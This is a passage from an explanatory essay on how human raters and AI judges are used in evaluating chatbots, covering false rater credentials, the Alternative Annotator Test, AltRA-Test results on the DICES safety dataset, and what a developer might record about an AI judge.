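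Even rare false claims can badly distort the figures for a small group. If 20 people in a pool of 1,000 can read Hausa and 2% of the other 980 falsely claim that they can, the profiles will show about 40 Hausa readers, about half of whom can't read it. The same number of false claims would hardly affect the total for a common language such as English.

Identity checks like those described in the Outlier complaints make it harder to rent an account, but a passport doesn't show whether its holder reads Hausa. A short reading test would be better evidence and would reveal much less about the person.

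Some raters may also ask a chatbot which answer is better, especially if they have too little time to read both. The record would then list a person's background alongside a model's judgment. If raters in Nigeria and Britain consult the same chatbot, their ratings will become more alike, and a real difference between the two groups could disappear from the data. Monitoring software might catch someone who pastes answers into another window, but not someone who uses a phone.

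### Paying for credentials

AI companies now also want people with professional expertise. A computer can test whether code runs, but there is no similar test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to the 凤凰网 feature, companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

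Advertised pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares platforms' median advertised rates for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the rates for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Workers' actual earnings also depend on how many hours they get.

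The shift to choosing evaluators for their credentials should make records of their qualifications more reliable, because a platform can check a lawyer's licence much more easily than where someone grew up. But it can also narrow the pool. A banker with ten years' experience in London could tell whether a chatbot's explanation of a loan is accurate, but not know whether a market trader in Lagos would understand it.

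### How a model becomes the judge

A developer can replace a human rater with a model using little more than a prompt. The prompt contains a user's question, two possible answers and instructions for choosing between them, and the model returns "A" or "B". That choice goes into the preference data in place of a person's, and training treats the two alike. The makers of Starling used GPT-4's preferences in this way. A model can also be used to produce a test score. It labels each answer, for instance as safe or unsafe, and the developer reports the share of safe ones.

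An AI judge's preferences come partly from the people who wrote its training text and rated its earlier answers, although the judge has no demographics of its own. Judges from different companies can give quite different verdicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku often labelled material in the operational misuse category unsafe when other judges labelled it safe. The judges agreed much more about violence and extremism. A developer could therefore change a safety score just by switching judges.

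Some developers take a majority vote of several models' judgments, but this doesn't necessarily bring the results closer to human judgment than using one model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments with a human consensus on how chatbots responded to users showing signs of psychosis. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. Their majority vote scored 0.74, about the same as Gemini alone.

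### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. A developer needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that both they and the model have labelled. The test then has five steps:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
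2. Count how often the model matched the others at least as well as that person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's result, because a model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model beats the person if its own result is significantly higher than what remains.
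4. Repeat this for each annotator, correcting for the number of comparisons.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose a model matches the other annotators better than an expert does on 12 of 100 items, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. Ties count for both, so the model's result is 0.82 and the expert's is 0.88. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the model has to exceed only 0.68, which it does by a statistically significant margin, so it counts as beating the expert despite its lower result. With the crowdworker allowance of 0.1, it would have to exceed 0.78, and 0.82 would not be significantly higher.

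Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed labels, a model can't do better than copying the majority. If the person set aside agreed with the majority, a model that copies it ties with that person. If the person disagreed, setting them aside removes a vote for their label but none for the majority's, so the model matches more of the remaining people than that person does.

Always matching the majority is a sensible ideal when the majority is usually right, as when raters count the colours in a photograph of a skin lesion, but a poor one for judging offence. If two British raters and one Nigerian rater disagree about a joke along national lines, the ideal model will always give the British raters' answer. Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem and point out that the one annotator who notices hate speech often belongs to an under-represented group. They suggest giving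 such annotators more weight, but a developer can do this only if it knows who they are.

### A narrow comparison group

If the three raters are all alike, the test won't reveal any such disagreement. Suppose the developer of the Lagos bank's chatbot checks its AI judge against three people in London who can't read Nigerian Pidgin. A pass would show that the judge could reasonably replace a fourth person like them, but it would be no evidence that customers in Lagos agree with the judge. The judge would also score better if it made the same mistakes about Pidgin as the three raters.

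Some comparison groups are very small. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examines the preferences of 19 AI judges, but its human check used seven raters and 23 pairs of answers. The researchers selected nearly all of those pairs because the models disagreed about them, so the paper uses the check to show that people can disagree in similar ways and doesn't estimate how often they do.

Raters in the same profession can disagree too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians rated 50 medical answers and had a kappa of only 0.47. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 was more lenient on 16 answers and stricter on one. A developer that had asked only the other clinician might have concluded that its judge was less lenient. Recording both people as "clinician" would not reveal this difference in strictness.

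Calderon and colleagues advise anyone who uses their test to report the annotators' profile, expertise, training and guidelines, and how much they agreed with one another. Replacing most human raters with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the need to describe the few who remain. Their backgrounds arguably matter more, because the case for using the judge depends on them.

### Agreement with demographic groups

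Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. It does this for many random samples of the items, and the model passes if

agreement after − agreement before + 0.1 × (1 − agreement before) > 0

in at least 95% of them. In other words, the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth.

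The method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can be applied to datasets that lack them, including seven of the 20 that Omar and colleagues tested. But a developer could therefore receive anonymous ratings from a vendor, show that a model can replace the raters, and never learn who they were.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, giving each the prompting method that worked best for it. The models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Every model they tried on restaurant reviews could replace the people who gave star ratings, but none could replace the people who judged how persuasive an argument was.

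In simulations of a pool with two groups that disagreed, a model that followed the larger group usually passed when that group had nine annotators and the other had one. A model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer random errors than the human annotators.

Omar and colleagues then looked for this problem in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset. Four models passed against the whole pool of raters: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. But when they ran the test separately for 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and Luna failed in two other groups.

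These results suggest, but don't establish, that the three models agree less with Latinx people. All the failures were narrow, and a failure means only that the data could not rule out a loss of agreement larger than the allowance. With 13 tests per model, a few narrow failures are unsurprising. The three failures for Latinx raters also depend on the same 22 people. The analysis includes all 123 raters, although DICES discarded 19 of them as unreliable.

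The test isn't very hard to pass on this dataset either. Agreement between the human raters was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. The allowance is therefore 0.08, so agreement could fall to just above 0.12 and the model would still pass. At that level, if the model used each label as often as people did, its agreement with individual raters would be only about 0.08, less than half of the raters' agreement with one another. Gemma passed in every group, but that doesn't mean it represents each group well.

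### What to record about an AI judge

Researchers can already document an AI annotator well. In their audit of annotation reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues named the version of Gemini they used and published the full prompt, including the permitted answers and the rules for choosing between them. They also described the academics whose labels they used to check the model. Academics were a suitable comparison group because the task was to read research papers.

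The record should include the AI judge's prompt because small changes to it can alter the verdict. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the same small Llama model judged about 2.5 million answers with three versions of a prompt. All three verdicts matched for 75% of the answers. A further round of judging settled nearly all the rest, so a reader would also need to know how that round worked.

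For the bank's chatbot, a useful record might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Made 40,000 of the 50,000 training comparisons and all the safety labels |
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of use |
| Prompt | Full text, including the criteria and four sample judgments |
| Material shown | The customer's question and both answers |
| Decision rules | Two verdicts per pair, with the answers in opposite orders; a person decides if they differ |
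| Human comparison group | 45 adults in Nigeria, 15 each with Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa as a first language; all read Pidgin |
| Items in the check | 100 pairs of answers to banking questions, half in English and half in Pidgin |
| Agreement | Between people and with the judge, separately for each language group |

A check of this kind takes little rating time. Omar and colleagues' method needs at least three ratings per item from each group and works fairly well with about 100 items, so three groups would have to provide 900 judgments. At two minutes each, that is 30 hours of work. The developer would have to test the judge again whenever it changed the model or the prompt, but it could reuse the human ratings until the chatbot's answers had changed so much that the old pairs no longer represented them.
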